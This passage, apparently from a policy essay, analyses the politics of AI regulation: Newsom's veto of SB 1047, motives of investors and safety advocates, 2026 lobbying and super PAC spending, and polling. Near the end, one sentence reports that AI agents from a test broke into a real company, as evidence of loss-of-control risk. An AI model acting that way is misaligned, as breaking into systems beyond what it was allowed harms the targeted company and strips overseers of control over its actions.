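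Newsom drew on the moderate arguments. He worried about curtailing innovation that serves the public, and his wish to regulate AI according to where it is used resembles use-based regulation. His first two objections are hard to satisfy together, because one implies that the bill covered too few models and the other that it was too strict with the models it covered. Regulating by use would solve this for lending or hiring, but not for a model that can help make a biological weapon. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued on his Substack, thezvi, that if companies could develop unsafe systems and only the use of those systems were restricted, nobody would be able to enforce the restrictions. On this view, the difficulty of enforcement, which opponents usually cite against AI rules, is a reason to regulate developers.

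Newsom's veto message may not have given all his reasons. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and also ignores the setting in which people use a model. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require audits or a shutdown capability, and it doesn't ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. This suggests that SB 1047's heavier duties mattered more to him than the message implied. He may also have changed his mind, since an expert group he had appointed reported between the two decisions. He also had the state's economy to consider, and he opened the message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

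### Belief, distrust and rivalry

Many people who make the intelligence argument believe it. Nick Bostrom spent years warning about superintelligence before he began to stress the harm of delay, so he is unlikely to be looking for an excuse to deregulate.

Distrust of government is another motive. Hays reports that Andreessen called regulating AI "the foundation of a new totalitarianism", which was more an objection to government power than a defense of any particular product. The old export rules on encryption and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic give this fear some basis. But distrust of government doesn't fully explain a campaign for a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, since that would shift power over AI from the states to Washington.

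Some opponents fear regulatory capture, which happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to supervise. Andreessen Horowitz warned Wiener that big technology companies have "armies of lawyers" to deal with new rules and start-ups do not. The worry grew after May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. A licence can keep competitors out, so the fear is reasonable for that proposal, but it fits SB 1047 less well. If the largest companies had wanted the bill as protection from start-ups, they would have supported it, but most opposed it. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* attributes their opposition to the fact that the bill targeted them.

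Rivalry with China comes up throughout the debate. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that this was the worst time to burden American companies because Chinese ones were catching up so fast. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also worries about Chinese AI but reaches a different conclusion about policy. He wants tighter limits on chip sales, which restrict American companies.

Support for open source is harder to explain by money alone. Mozilla and EleutherAI are non-profits, and many people who share open models earn nothing from them. Others do profit, including Nvidia and Hugging Face, which has built a business on hosting such models.

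Investors' financial interest is easy to document. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, and cited this as proof that it understood the technology. The firm probably does understand it better than most legislators, but it also stands to lose money if regulation makes those companies less valuable.

### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Project On Government Oversight found that this was 61% more than in the same quarter of 2025. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

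These totals don't show how much money went into fighting safety rules. Companies also lobby about taxes, government contracts and chip exports, and they disagree with each other about regulation. Anthropic, which favours stronger safeguards than most of its competitors, spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

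### The 2026 elections

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 elections. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The total includes money from both sides of the argument about regulation, and the two main super PAC networks are on opposite sides.

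| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Light regulation, with one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, $25 million | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic has given millions to an associated non-profit |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

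The figures for Leading the Future's donors and for the Bores race come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports the donations to Public First's side and notes that Anthropic did not allow the non-profit to spend its money on elections.

Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary in June, even though supporters of AI safety rules spent nearly twice as much on his race as their opponents did. As Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat doesn't show that voters rejected safety rules.

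AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races. They became cautious after the primaries, and Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most they spent on a close race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election.

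The safety side had losses too. In a Florida House race, Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 on Scott Singer, who lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported. That spending shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

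Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's strategy of trying to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the two industries together spent $250 million, and that most of the money in competitive races went to losing candidates. But the threat of spending can also influence legislators who are never targeted, and election results don't measure this influence.

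### Who gains from alarm about AI

Safety advocates have interests too. Rules that made it harder to release open-weight models could bring customers to Anthropic. A reputation for caution also helps the company recruit staff and sell to businesses. Donors are more likely to support a safety group if they think the danger is urgent, and researchers can build careers on the same belief.

James O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture at University College Cork, goes much further in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calling the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that AI executives attract investment by warning about a disaster only they can prevent, and that these warnings draw attention away from people AI already harms, such as workers under algorithmic surveillance. He adds that philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as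 much good as possible with limited resources, have funded much of the research on extreme risks and so influenced what researchers study.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls artificial general intelligence "the argument to end all other arguments". In its view, both promises and warnings about such systems make AI companies seem more powerful than they are. The promises also make AI's present harms look small. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has dismissed concern about AI's energy use, arguing that advanced AI offers the best chance of solving climate change.

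These criticisms explain some corporate behaviour but not all the warnings. O'Sullivan thinks that the role executives have given themselves requires "minimal regulation", yet many people who warn about catastrophe want strict regulation. Bostrom was writing about these dangers before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Agents from a test have also broken into a real company, so the risk of losing control of AI is no longer only hypothetical.

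In her September 2026 essay for The Capitol Forum, Zephyr Teachout objects to what AI companies ask for after raising the alarm. She says they want a regulator of their own, a ban on state rules, and permission to cooperate with each other in ways that competition law forbids. She gives three possible reasons. Many of their founders and investors come from an internet industry used to special treatment, especially under Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for users' posts. Their staff know more about forecasting than about law. And immunity from existing law could be worth trillions of dollars.

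Section 230 was part of the same act that provoked John Perry Barlow's declaration about the internet. Barlow rejected ordinary law online, while the companies Teachout criticises want to replace it with special rules, and both positions would make ordinary law apply less.

Her criticism doesn't apply to every proposal for a new AI law, because special rules can exist alongside ordinary ones. Boeing needs the FAA's approval for its aircraft, and people can still sue it after a crash. It is therefore useful to ask whether an AI company's proposal adds duties or removes existing ones. A federal law that required safety tests but blocked lawsuits would do both.

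### Why motive does not settle the matter

An argument can be correct even if the person making it has something to gain. Andreessen would profit from lighter regulation whether or not regulation is harmful, and Anthropic might profit from stronger rules whether or not its models are dangerous. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, both sides would be wrong even when one claim is the direct negation of the other, which is impossible.

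Motives matter more when people have to take a claim on trust. Anyone can read SB 1047 and see whether it covered adapted models, so it didn't matter that the person pointing this out was an investor. Few outsiders can check what a start-up spends on training, or how dangerous a company's unreleased model is. In those cases it is sensible to ask whichever side makes the claim for the accounts or the test results.

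### Whether the arguments persuade people

Narrow versions of these arguments seem to persuade legislators more than the strong versions do. California's legislators amended SB 1047 in response to specific complaints but still passed it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of the ban had argued that conflicting state rules would slow American AI. Senators opposed the ban for various reasons, including worries about children's safety and states' rights, so the vote doesn't show that they considered and rejected the intelligence argument.

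The public also views the industry unfavourably, but much of the evidence is about local data centres. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. In November 2026 voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People can oppose a data centre near their homes and still believe that AI will cure diseases.

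A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, came closer to testing the intelligence argument. Asked to choose between rules and speed, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But the question didn't mention any specific consequence of slower development, such as waiting longer for a new medicine.
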